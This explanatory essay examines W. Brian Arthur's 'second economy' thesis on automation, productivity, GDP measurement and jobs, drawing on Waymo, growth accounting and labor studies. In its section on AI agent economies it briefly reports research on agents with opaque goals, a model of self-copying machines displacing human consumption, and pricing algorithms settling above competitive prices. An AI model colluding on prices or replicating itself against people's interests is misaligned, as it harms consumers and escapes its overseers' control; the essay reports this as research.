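# W. Brian Arthur's "second economy" thesis: autonomous digital systems, jobs and the distribution of wealth

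## What Arthur means by a second economy

The second economy is the economist W. Brian Arthur's term for the network of digital business processes that people design but do not directly run. Arthur argued that these processes, which pass information between computers with no clerk in between, had come to run a large part of business in rich countries. He expected them to keep producing wealth for the rest of the century and beyond, but doubted that they would provide jobs. Since most people get their income through a job, he concluded that the main economic problem was shifting from producing prosperity to distributing it. He introduced the term in *The second economy* (2011), an essay in the business journal McKinsey Quarterly, and developed the idea in the same journal in *Where is technology taking the economy?* (2017).

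Arthur has degrees in electrical engineering, operations research, mathematics and economics, and is an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for research on complex systems. His best-known work is on increasing returns, the tendency of firms that get ahead to get further ahead, for instance because each new user makes a network more valuable to the next. He showed how small accidents early in a market's development can lock it in to a single dominant firm.

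### The 2011 essay

Arthur's first example is airport check-in. Around 1990 a passenger took a paper ticket to a counter, where an agent registered the passenger on a computer, notified the flight and checked in the luggage. By 2011 the passenger put a card into a machine and had a boarding pass, a receipt and a luggage tag three or four seconds later. The airline's computers look up the name and query other machines for the flight's status, the passenger's travel history, seat choice and lounge access, and Transportation Security Administration records. For a foreign trip they also check with passport control and immigration at the destination. Other programs start adjusting the seating to balance the weight in the fuselage. Some of this traffic continues after the passenger has walked away.

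The other example is freight passing through Rotterdam into central Europe. People with clipboards used to register each arrival, check the manifest, fill out the paperwork and telephone ahead to the next destination. Now the shipment goes through a portal that reads radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that transmit an identifying number. The portal automatically records the goods, dispatches them, and exchanges messages with the shipper, the suppliers and the depots along the route. The system reroutes the shipment if a better route becomes available.

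In both cases, something happens in what Arthur calls the physical economy, which consists of people, goods and tasks done in person. Machines then exchange messages about it, and these lead to a physical action, such as printing a tag or dispatching a truck. The second economy does the checking, recording and notifying that clerks used to do between physical steps, but makes nothing tangible itself.

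Arthur calls a system "autonomous" when people may design it but are not directly involved in running it. The word describes only the system's operation, so people can still write the software, set its rules and own what it earns. Wladawsky-Berger, an early reader of the essay who had worked on self-managing computer systems at IBM, compared the second economy to the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and digestion without conscious effort. IBM's systems were meant to configure and repair themselves under policies set by human operators, and it is sensible to read Arthur's adjectives "self-configuring" and "self-healing" the same way.

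His sense of "intelligent", borrowed from biology, is just as modest. An organism counts as intelligent if it senses something, changes its internal state and reacts appropriately. An *E. coli* bacterium swims toward higher concentrations of glucose, and a jellyfish, which has a net of nerves but no brain, closes around food that drifts near. A thermostat would also meet this definition, so the claim that the economy is becoming intelligent is weaker than it sounds. But Arthur thinks that very many simple responses, connected across the world, give the economy a nervous system, as the Industrial Revolution gave it muscles.

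Arthur's second economy involves what he calls collective automation, in which many servers belonging to different organizations share work such as the check-in agent's. The economist John Maynard Keynes warned in 1930 of "technological unemployment", job loss that occurs when labor is saved faster than new uses for it are found. Arthur supposes that Keynes would have pictured individual robots replacing individual factory workers. The second economy is not another name for online shopping or the technology industry. When someone buys shoes on a website, the purchase is a human act, but the card check, the stock count and the order to the warehouse that follow are part of the second economy. A steel mill's automatic billing belongs to it as much as anything in Silicon Valley does.

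The boundary of the concept is unclear, though. Arthur's list of what the second economy does includes helping architects design buildings, helping diagnose patients and guiding keyhole surgery. A person is directly involved in each, so by his own definition these are computer-assisted work, not autonomous processes. Anyone measuring the second economy has to decide whether to count them.

### What the 2017 essay adds

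In 2017 Arthur kept the concept but shifted its emphasis, placing it in a history of three "morphings", his word for the qualitative changes that digital technology goes through every 20 years or so. In the 1970s and 1980s microchips made calculation fast and cheap, which allowed computer-aided design and let managers track inventory in real time. In the 1990s and 2000s networks linked computers. The second economy dates from this period, as does the wave of offshoring, since an architecture firm in Seattle could now leave detailed drawings to cheaper staff in Budapest.

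The latest change began around 2010 with cheap sensors, which produced masses of data. Engineers developed algorithms to use it. To Arthur's surprise, these algorithms learned associations statistically instead of working by logic and explicit rules. They associate a certain pattern of pixels with "cat", for example, and a certain customer profile with "issue a mortgage". He had thought only people could make associations.

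The result is what Arthur calls external intelligence, an ability to sense a situation and act appropriately that lies in algorithms and machines rather than in workers' heads. Businesses can draw on it as they would on a library. Arthur describes a phone app from a Chinese financial technology company that lends money to people while they shop. One algorithm identifies the customer by voice, others query bank accounts, credit history and social media, and others weigh the findings and produce a loan offer, all within seconds. The company combined existing components to do what a loan officer once did.

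Arthur compares this with the spread of printing in Europe in the 15th and 16th centuries. Printing made information once held in monastery manuscripts available to lay readers, which sped up the Renaissance, the Reformation and the rise of science. Intelligence is the *use* of information, so he sees no reason why moving it outside the head should matter less. The comparison is imperfect, because printed books could reach anyone who could read and pay for them, whereas an algorithm that was once in a worker's head can end up on a company's private servers. Arthur's answer is that the components of external intelligence are hard to own and tend to pass into the public domain, and that companies can gather data from nonproprietary sources.

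### The argument in five premises

Taken together, the two essays make the following argument:

1. Digital processes are taking over work in the service sector, much of it white-collar work.
2. Displaced farm workers once moved into factories and displaced factory workers into services, but no further refuge of that kind is left.
3. New kinds of jobs will not arrive soon enough, or in large enough numbers, to make up for those that disappear.
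4. Jobs are the main means by which people get access to what the economy produces.
5. The economy already produces enough, in principle, for everyone.

Arthur concludes that distribution, meaning who gets what and how, becomes the main economic problem. This conclusion depends largely on his doubt that new jobs will replace those lost. If new work does arrive, displaced workers can move into it as they did before, and wages can continue to distribute what the economy produces. In 2011 Arthur allowed that some new part of the economy might yet generate a whole new set of jobs, but by 2017 he was "not convinced" that it would. That year he also declared that the economy had reached the "Keynes point", at which enough is produced, and that a "distributive era" had begun.

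### The people behind autonomous systems

The 2017 essay opens at Oslo airport, where Arthur checked in for a flight without meeting anyone. A screen showed him how to attach the luggage tag and where to put the bag. Computers had taken over part of the agent's job, and Arthur did another part himself.

Driverless taxis are a harder test, because their makers describe them as fully autonomous. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote assistance agents who respond to help requests from a car's software. They do not steer, and the software can reject their advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent and less than two minutes of agent time per ride. These figures exclude depot staff and engineers, so the total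 labor per ride is greater.

It is not known how often the agents step in. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, and all of them refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The office also found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. According to a federal investigation cited in the report, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

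During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars needed human help at once. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a person. With nearly a third of the city dark, these requests formed a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer, as Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company paused its service in the area and began changing the software so that cars would need less confirmation.

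Arthur's definition is therefore too strict to fit the robotaxi. People help run it, a little on an ordinary day and heavily when something unusual happens. His argument about jobs can still hold, because it requires only that each ride take much less labor, and a couple of minutes of remote help is a small fraction of a driver's time. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A Waymo ride can therefore involve both automation and offshoring, which Arthur treated in 2011 as separate causes of job loss, with automation much the larger.

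### The Los Angeles forecast

In October 2011, Arthur also predicted that if he were driving in Los Angeles in 15 years' time (October 2026), it would likely be in a driverless car, in traffic where the cars were "in a conversation" with one another.

That month Waymo extended its driverless Los Angeles service down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes three cars entering a closed section of Route 101 six days earlier. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets but continued rides on surface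 streets. Driverless cars therefore carry passengers in Los Angeles, on schedule, but not on the freeways. They are also a very small part of the traffic, since the fleet numbered 3,000 nationwide in February.

Arthur was mostly wrong about how driverless cars would work. Each Waymo vehicle carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo explains that its software combines these signals, predicts how other road users will behave and generates a path for the car. The software does not depend on messages from other cars to make these predictions. Waymo trains "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then uses them to train smaller "student" models that run on board. A separate onboard system checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks the unsafe ones, according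 to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

In the 2017 version of his forecast, Arthur described cars in special lanes exchanging signals with each other, with road markers and with traffic lights, so that intelligent behavior emerged from the whole system without a central controller. The Federal Communications Commission had set aside radio spectrum for connected vehicles in 1999, but in 2020 it reassigned part of it to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, according to GAO (2022), the audit agency of the US Congress. Coordination between cars might still have been useful during the San Francisco power cut, when some robotaxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, suggests that such jams may be hard to clear if operators treat each car as independent.

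A network does matter to Waymo's cars, but on a slower cycle. Software flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company then generates better alternatives as training data, tests the result in simulation and sends an update to the fleet. This is external intelligence in Arthur's sense, because the driving skill is no longer held by a human driver. Arthur's account of sensors and learned associations fits this system better than his picture of vehicles communicating with one another does.

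The difference affects who profits. The skill lies in models that Waymo trained on its own driving records. If it came from open exchanges among everyone's cars, no single firm would own it. Waymo insists that nothing can substitute for its more than 200 million driverless miles. It has an interest in saying so, but if it is even partly right, Arthur was too quick to assume that data can't easily be owned, and his earlier work on increasing returns is the better guide to this market.

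### Economies of AI agents

Newer research on AI agents, programs that take a general instruction and carry out a plan of many steps, centers on machines that exchange messages. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which such agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy and the reverse. They expect that, by default, a vast and highly permeable sandbox economy will emerge without anyone planning it.

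Tomašev and colleagues give an example that can be compared with Arthur's check-in kiosk. Two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and each has an AI assistant that knows their wider preferences. The assistants bid against each other through a third agent. One gives way in return for a payment in virtual currency, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its user. Arthur's kiosk ran a fixed series of checks, with no budget and nothing to bargain over. Agents that set terms and make deals therefore add to his concept. Their generality is also an addition, since Tomašev and colleagues see them as "flexible" capital that can take on mental work across many occupations, where earlier inventions improved one narrow field at a time.

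The designers of a freight portal, one of Arthur's examples, know what it is for. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that developers build today's agents by machine learning, which leaves the agents' goals opaque. Even if an agent is optimizing something, nobody can be sure what. The description "people design it but do not run it" therefore overstates how far people design these agents. Hadfield and Koh also discuss a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If the market cannot perfectly tell the fast-copying machines from the rest, they spread until all economic activity consists of machines making machines and human consumption falls to zero. This is only a model, but it challenges Arthur's assumption that whatever the second economy produces will be available for people to share.

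These papers also describe ways of losing out that are unrelated to employment. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, along with evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Tomašev and colleagues point to early findings that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and they worry that bargaining at machine speed would multiply such advantages. They also warn of sudden collapses like the "flash crash" of 2010, which many attribute to automated trading. In Arthur's argument, people lose access to output because they lose their jobs, but in an economy of agents someone could keep a job and still do badly by paying higher prices or having a weaker assistant.

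### Arthur on generative AI

Arthur returned to the subject in *What Makes Us Human* (2025), a dialogue with Long Chen, president of the Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou. He says the latest leap came in 2022 with generative AI, which can draft real estate contracts, design mechanical tools and write computer programs. He again compares the change to printing, and expects its full effects to take 10 to 15 years, or even 25 to 40, to appear.

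Arthur has added more highly trained professions to his list of exposed occupations over time. In 2011 he named typists, bookkeepers, draftsmen and paralegals, and thought that people would still do work that needs human judgment, such as medicine and teaching. In 2017 he added radiologists. Now he names lawyers, architects and engineers, and says that AI will automate their work "partially", which leaves open how many of them will keep their jobs. He also mentions a future four-hour work week. The published text was edited and the figure may be a slip, perhaps for a four-day week; in 2017 he had predicted only shorter weeks and more job-sharing. Besides income, he worries in the dialogue about the great sense of accomplishment people have drawn from creating, building and planning things, and he is not sure that they will be more satisfied once machines do this for them.

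## How large the second economy is, and whether GDP can measure it

In a sidebar to the 2011 essay, Arthur gave what he called a "very rough" estimate of the second economy's size. US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, had grown by 2.5 to 3 percent a year since 1995, and studies credited 65 to 100 percent of that growth to digitization. He therefore assumed that the second economy would raise productivity across the whole economy by about 2.4 percent a year in the long term. If the labor force stays constant, output grows at the same rate and doubles in about 30 years. Arthur counted the whole addition as the second economy, so by 2025 it would be as large as the physical economy had been in 1995.

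This result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At the low end of Arthur's own ranges, growth is about 1.6 percent a year (65 percent of 2.5 percent), which makes the second economy 62 percent as large as the 1995 economy. At the high end, growth of 3 percent a year makes it 143 percent as large. Arthur accepted that people could dispute the figures, but thought this missed his point that the second economy is no "small add-on".

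Arthur also predicted that the second economy would surpass the physical economy within two to three decades. The sidebar's calculation doesn't establish this, because it holds the physical economy at its 1995 size. If digitization accounts for only 65 percent of productivity growth, the other 35 percent makes the physical economy larger, as does any growth in the workforce.

### Productivity since 1995

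Official figures now cover all 30 years, from 1995 to 2025. Over that period, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) index of output per hour in private business rose from 61.6 to 118.7, according to *Private Business Sector*, a table in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. That is a rise of 93 percent, or 2.2 percent a year. Productivity growth from all sources was therefore below the 2.4 percent a year that Arthur expected from the second economy alone.

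The table below puts the actual growth rate into his calculation, using unrounded rates.

| Growth credited to the second economy | Percent a year | Size in 2025, as a percentage of the 1995 economy |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur's low end (65 percent of 2.5) | 1.6 | 62 |
| Arthur's assumption | 2.4 | 104 |
| Arthur's high end (all of 3) | 3.0 | 143 |
| 65 percent of actual growth | 1.4 | 53 |
| All actual growth | 2.2 | 93 |

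Arthur's starting figure was accurate when he wrote, since productivity grew by 2.7 percent a year from 1995 to 2011. But most of that growth came early. It averaged about 3.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2005, 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2019, and 2.3 percent from 2019 to 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary widely, and the increase over the whole year was smaller, judging by the title of BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

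A comparison over a longer period is less favorable to Arthur. Productivity outside farming has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The 30 years after 1995 were about average, and an economy without networked computers could also double its output per hour in roughly three decades. Digitization may have replaced older sources of growth that were running out, but the totals alone are not evidence that a new economy has appeared in addition to the old one.

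### A share of growth is not a separate economy

Economists arrive at figures such as "65 to 100 percent" through growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its sources:

output growth = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labor's share × growth of labor) + growth of total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor. It includes the effects of better technology and organization, as well as measurement errors.

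Growth accounting can estimate how much output would be lost without a piece of software, but it does not find a second economy with its own output. Suppose new dispatching software lets a port move 110 containers a day instead of 100, with the same cranes and crew. A growth accountant can credit the extra ten to the software, but nobody could pick out which ten it moved, and without cranes it would move none. Arthur himself says that the second economy produces nothing tangible, so his image of "another American economy anchored off San Francisco" is misleading.

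"Digitization" in such studies also differs from the second economy, because it includes computers that people operate at their desks and the factories that make computers. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, credit the fast growth of 1995–2004, which Arthur relied on, largely to information technology. TFP in the manufacture of computers and electronics grew by more than 10 percent a year, prices fell, and businesses invested heavily in the cheaper machines. After 2004 the rate dropped to 2.2 percent a year. Much of the growth that Arthur attributed to the second economy therefore began in the physical economy, in the production of chips.

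Some of the boom fits his concept better. Baily and colleagues cite a finding by Oliner and Sichel that, early in the boom, retailers and wholesalers added as much to productivity growth by reorganizing their supply chains as the makers of information technology did. That reorganization resembles Arthur's example of freight passing through Rotterdam. These gains faded too, as TFP growth in trade fell from 2.6 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.2 percent in 2004–2023.

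A more recent breakdown gives digital technology a smaller role than Arthur did. In the *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026), US output grows by 2.33 percent a year. Computer and communications equipment contributes 0.22 percentage points of this and software 0.20. TFP growth adds 0.17 points in computer and electronics manufacturing and 0.07 in computer systems design. Together these come to about 0.66 points, or 38 percent of the growth that did not come from labor. At that pace, digital technology would add only about 22 percent to the economy in 30 years. This count is probably too low because it omits efficiency gains in industries that *use* computers, such as retailing. Including those gains would require knowing how much of a shop's improvement came from its software, which cannot be determined from the accounts.

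### The official digital economy

The closest official statistic is an estimate of the digital economy by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP. In 2022, the latest year for which BEA lists an estimate, the digital economy amounted to $2.6 trillion, or 10.0 percent of GDP, according to BEA's *Digital Economy*.

BEA's *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023) measures certain products: computer hardware and software, the margins earned on online sales, digital services that customers pay for, such as cloud computing and telecommunications, and some federal digital services. Software is the largest item, at 24 percent. A phone subscription therefore counts, but a steel mill's automatic billing counts only through the software and computing that the mill buys. The official digital economy also employed 8.9 million people, who were paid $1.3 trillion, half of its total value. Arthur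 defined the second economy by the absence of people, so BEA's 10 percent figure neither confirms nor refutes his estimate.

A wider definition gives a much larger figure. *US Digital Economy Output Reached 18 Percent of GDP in 2024* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a study by Deighton and Kornfeld that also includes advertising and content creation and puts the total at $4.9 trillion. Both estimates group together digital activity that the national accounts already include, so neither should be added to GDP.

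### Free services and the zero-GDP economy

By 2017 productivity growth had been weak for a decade, and Arthur asked why the new technology was not increasing it. He answered that GDP counts goods and services at their prices, and many digital services have no price.

An economy that spends 90 on bread and 10 on letters has a GDP of 100. If free email replaces letters, GDP falls to 90, although people have as much bread as before and can still send messages. If they spend the 10 they saved on something new, such as haircuts, GDP returns to 100 and they have email as well. Arthur acknowledges such offsets but thinks free services lower GDP on balance.

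He adds that productivity, which he defines here as GDP per worker, falls too, but that doesn't follow. If nine bakers and one letter carrier each produce 10 and the letter carrier becomes unemployed, the other nine produce 90, and output per worker is still 10. If the letter carrier then becomes a barber who also produces 10, GDP returns to 100 and productivity stays at 10. Productivity falls only if the letter carrier ends up in less productive work, or if letter carriers had produced more than the average worker.

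Arthur's argument also needs a distinction between nominal GDP, which values output at current prices, and real GDP, which holds prices constant to track quantities. Nominal GDP should fall to 90, because people are spending less. The difficulty is with real GDP. If statisticians treated email as a cheaper kind of letter, they would value the same number of messages at the old price, and real GDP would stay at 100, or rise if people sent more. If they record only the loss of letters and leave out email because it has no price, real GDP also falls to 90.

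Advertising pays for many free services, but GDP still does not fully count them. BEA's FAQ page *Where is research and development (R&D) in the space economy statistics?* explains that the national accounts treat the output of such services as an input bought by the advertiser. If a bakery pays an email company 2 to advertise to its users, that 2 is a cost of making and selling bread, and GDP remains at 90 unless the price of bread rises.

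Arthur imagines an extreme case in which autonomous processes provide everything at no cost. Nothing has a price and nobody has a job or a wage, so GDP is zero even though everyone is provided for. He says productivity would also be zero, but if nobody works, output per worker is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Only nominal GDP is certain to be zero, because real GDP, measured at the prices people paid before everything became free, could be larger than ever.

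GDP in a fully automated economy would fall to zero only if people received goods without paying for them. If the owners of the machines charge for what they produce, GDP is positive even when wages are zero, and all of it is income for the owners. The thought experiment shows that GDP is a poor measure of welfare in an extreme case, but by assuming that goods are free, it leaves out the problem that worries Arthur, which is how people get access to them.

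### Whether free services explain the slowdown

Free services, however valuable they are, can explain the fall in productivity growth after 2005 only if the value missing from GDP grew much faster after 2005 than before. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2005 pace until 2019, output per hour would have been about 25 percent higher than it was.

Estimates by BEA economist Rachel Soloveichik are far too small to fill this gap. In *Free Media and Information*, Soloveichik estimates that including free digital content would add $159 billion to GDP in 2016, less than 1 percent. It would raise annual growth by 0.11 percentage points in both 1995–2005 and 2005–2017, so the slowdown between the two periods would be just as large.

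Baily and colleagues, citing 2016 work by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, conclude that neither the timing nor the size of the measurement problems appears to explain the slowdown. The economist Chad Syverson argued in 2017 that the slowdown had occurred in dozens of countries, and that its size was unrelated to how intensively each country used or produced digital technology. If uncounted digital services were the cause, the countries that used them most should have had the largest slowdowns.

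Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and their co-authors have tried to value free services by asking what people would accept to give them up. They call the resulting measure GDP-B, for "benefit". In online surveys of 65,000 people, US respondents wanted an average of $48 to go without Facebook for a month (Public News Service, 2019). That is $576 a year, or about $58 billion for every 100 million users. Other services may be worth more than Facebook, so Arthur has a point about the *level* of welfare. But GDP also leaves out most of what people would pay for clean water or antibiotics beyond the price. Adding such benefits for digital services alone would make the digital era look better than earlier ones because economists had measured it differently.

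A stronger case for mismeasurement involves business investment. When firms write software and reorganize around it, they create lasting value that official statistics only partly record. Tapp, van Ark and Schreyer (2026), in the *International Productivity Monitor*, summarize research by Bounfour and colleagues suggesting that official figures may understate US TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year for this reason. At that upper limit, the understatement would be as large as the whole slowdown in labor productivity growth. The effect can reverse later, when the earlier investment starts to raise output that the statistics do count. The same research finds much smaller effects in Europe and Japan.

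### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has a simpler explanation for the slowdown. He argues that the technology delivered most of its gains early, and Arthur quotes his view that the computer revolution "reached its climax in the dot-com era of the 1990s". Baily and colleagues describe a similar argument Gordon makes about the great inventions of 1870–1970. A city can gain the health benefits of sewers only once, and growth slows when everyone has them. By analogy, an airline can replace its check-in clerks with kiosks only once. If Gordon is right, the second economy can be large without being the engine of growth that Arthur expects for the rest of the century.

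The record from 2005 to 2019 fits Gordon's view better than Arthur's. The recovery since then is harder for Gordon to explain, but it also counts against Arthur's 2017 statement that there was "no reason" for GDP or productivity to keep growing as they traditionally had, since both have grown while automation has advanced.

It is too early to credit the recovery to AI. In the BEA-BLS account, the faster output growth of 2021–2024 came from labor, while TFP grew slightly more slowly than before. TFP grew faster in nine of the 11 industries that used AI most than in the economy as a whole, but BEA does not claim that AI was the cause. Baily and colleagues see suggestive evidence that generative AI will have longer-lasting effects than a one-time improvement, because it prompts further inventions and makes research more efficient. If they are right, Gordon's comparison with sewers would no longer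 apply, because sewers do not help people invent further improvements.

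## Whether new jobs replace the ones that disappear

Arthur based his worry about jobs on the same figure he used to estimate the second economy's size. In 2011 he wrote that if productivity rises by 2.4 percent in a year, either the same number of people produce 2.4 percent more or 2.4 percent fewer people produce the same amount. He thought both were happening and that together they put steady downward pressure on jobs.

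The effect on jobs depends on how fast output grows:

growth in hours worked ≈ growth in output − growth in productivity

Productivity growth alone does not determine whether jobs will disappear, because hours worked also depend on output. If productivity rises by 2.4 percent, hours fall by 2.4 percent when output is flat, hold steady when output also grows by 2.4 percent, and rise by 1.1 percent when output grows by 3.5 percent. In estimating the size of the second economy, Arthur held the labor force constant and assumed output would grow as fast as productivity, which implies no net loss of jobs. If hours had instead shrunk by 1 percent a year, output would have grown by only about 1.4 percent a year, and after 30 years the economy would have grown by half instead of doubling.

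Fast productivity growth has not usually come with high unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers' pay, points to the late 1990s, when productivity growth jumped, unemployment fell very low and ordinary workers' wages rose. Arthur took his growth figure partly from those years. He thought the second economy helped explain the joblessness after the 2008–09 recession, but the institute blames weak spending by households, businesses and governments. Unemployment did fall as the economy recovered.

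### The standard case

The lump-of-labor fallacy is the belief that higher productivity must reduce employment because "there is only a finite amount of work to do". The blog EconoSpeak quotes this definition by David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, and objects that economists use the charge as an excuse for not doing an analysis. The objection has merit. If the amount of work is not fixed, new jobs are possible, but they may still come too late or in the wrong places, and Arthur never claimed that they were impossible.

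Autor argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that most jobs combine several tasks, and when a machine does some of them more cheaply or reliably, the others usually become more valuable. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of bank tellers grew from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened many more of them, helped by deregulation. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. Tellers still declined as a share of the workforce, and Autor warns against treating the case as typical.

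Higher productivity also leaves people with money to spend on other things. Agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Households spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on health care, restaurant meals and haircuts, which take a lot of labor. By Autor's calculation, an average worker in 2015 could have earned as much as an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Few people made that choice, which suggests their wants had grown with their incomes.

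The task model of automation brings these effects together. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that either workers or machines can do. Suppose that a bank makes 100 loans a week and that each takes a loan officer five hours, or 500 hours in all. Three things then happen:

- Software takes over three of the five hours, which cuts the total to 200. This is the displacement effect.
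- Loans become cheaper, and customers take out 150 of them, which brings the total back to 300 hours. This is part of the productivity effect. The rest occurs in other industries, where customers spend what they have saved.
- The bank needs someone to spend an hour per loan on a new task, such as checking the software's decisions. This reinstatement effect adds 150 hours, for a total of 450.

The bank still needs 50 fewer hours than before, so total employment holds up only if other industries add those hours, which the model does not guarantee. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Arthur was therefore right that the balance had moved against workers, although employment was still growing.

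### Nineteen countries over 37 years

Arthur's evidence comes mostly from industries that have automated, such as airlines, where he could see fewer people behind the desk. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, also looked for jobs that automation creates elsewhere. They studied 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007 and measured technological progress by the growth of total factor productivity. A boom in one country can raise both productivity and employment there, so for each country they used the same industry's average productivity growth in the other countries.

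They then estimated how productivity growth affected employment through four channels. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

| Channel | Effect on employment per year | Over 37 years |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's own productivity growth | −0.22 | −8.2 |
| Productivity growth among its suppliers | +0.35 | +13.1 |
| Productivity growth among its customers | +0.05 | +1.9 |
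| Higher incomes and spending in the whole economy | +0.30 | +11.1 |
| Net effect | +0.48 | +17.8 |

Industries that became more productive did shed workers, as Arthur observed, but the job gains in other industries were about three times as large. Arthur's second economy developed in telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport, which were among the industries that created the most jobs in other industries.

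The study is only a partial reply to Arthur. Total factor productivity includes every kind of improvement, so the estimates do not isolate automation, and the data end before the algorithms he described in 2017 came into use. Autor and Salomons also found that, although workers kept their jobs, productivity growth reduced labor's share of income by about 6 percentage points over the period.

### The last refuge, the horse and the factory

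Arthur knew the historical argument and gave three reasons for doubting that it would hold again.

In 2011 Arthur called services the "last repository of jobs". Autor quotes a similar warning from a 1961 *TIME* article, which said that automation was starting to eliminate office jobs after service and office work had made up for many lost factory jobs. Services also cover too many kinds of work to count as a single refuge. After 1980 clerical and sales jobs shrank as a share of US employment, while professional and managerial jobs grew, and so did low-paid personal services. Displaced workers could therefore move from one service job to another, but those without a college degree often moved to a worse one. Arthur made that point himself in 2017, when he counted low-paying, part-time and gig work among the forms of technological unemployment.

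His second reason was a comparison with horses, which he took from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT. Horses lost their work when motor vehicles arrived and never found any other. But horses had little to offer except muscle power and could not learn new jobs. They also had no wages to spend, so they created no demand for new goods or services. The people who worked with horses are a better comparison. Blacksmiths and stable hands lost their trades, but new jobs appeared in the motels and fast-food restaurants that served motorists. The horse resembles a worker who can do only one thing, like the laborer in Autor's article who is expert with a shovel but cannot operate an excavator. Workers in general would be in the horse's position only if machines could do everything people do for less than it costs a person to live.

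The third reason was offshoring, which Arthur said had destroyed whole industries and "jobs that were not replaced". The closest well-studied case is the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after 2000. Early research supported him, finding that the areas that competed most directly with China lost factory jobs and that other local employers did not make up the loss.

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) extended the study to 2019 with census and payroll records that follow individual workers. They compared local labor markets that were more and less exposed to Chinese competition. They found that the lost factory jobs did not return, but after 2010 the exposed places more than made up for them with jobs in retail, hospitality, medical services and schools, mostly in lower-paying industries. Few former factory workers moved into these jobs. Almost all of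 the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first US jobs in the area. The former factory workers were more likely to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to find work in another area.

The number of jobs in these places recovered, contrary to what Arthur expected, but he was largely right about the workers who had lost their jobs, because their earnings did not recover. A count of total employment, like the one Autor and Salomons used, does not capture those lost earnings.

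### The exchange with Marc Andreessen

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, challenged Arthur on the firm's podcast in 2018. He borrowed the economist Milton Friedman's argument that human wants are infinite and nobody can foresee the next ones. Air conditioning, for example, began as a luxury and became something people expect. Andreessen suggested that psychiatry might become a basic right, with half the population working as psychiatrists to the other half. He added that US unemployment had fallen below 4 percent that day and that productivity growth was low, which one would not expect during an unprecedented technological disruption.

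Arthur conceded, "I think there'll be plenty of new jobs invented," but said they would often come only after "a big lag". His example was Britain in the 1850s, where the economy was booming while children worked in mills. He thought it had taken 30 to 60 years for workers to share properly in the new wealth.

This is a much weaker claim than the one in the 2011 essay, where he wrote that human jobs were disappearing into the second economy, "Not to reappear". That may still be true of particular occupations, such as typing pool work, but it no longer describes employment as a whole. If new jobs eventually come, the distributive era is a long transition, and help for displaced workers might be enough to get through it. But a lag of 30 to 60 years would outlast most careers, and even a recovery within about 15 years came too late for the former factory workers in the China study.

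Andreessen's argument also has a gap. If wants are unlimited, people will always want more output, but that demand creates jobs only if producing the output requires people. And if productivity growth was too low in 2018 to suggest much disruption, low unemployment that year is weak evidence of what would happen if automation were fast.

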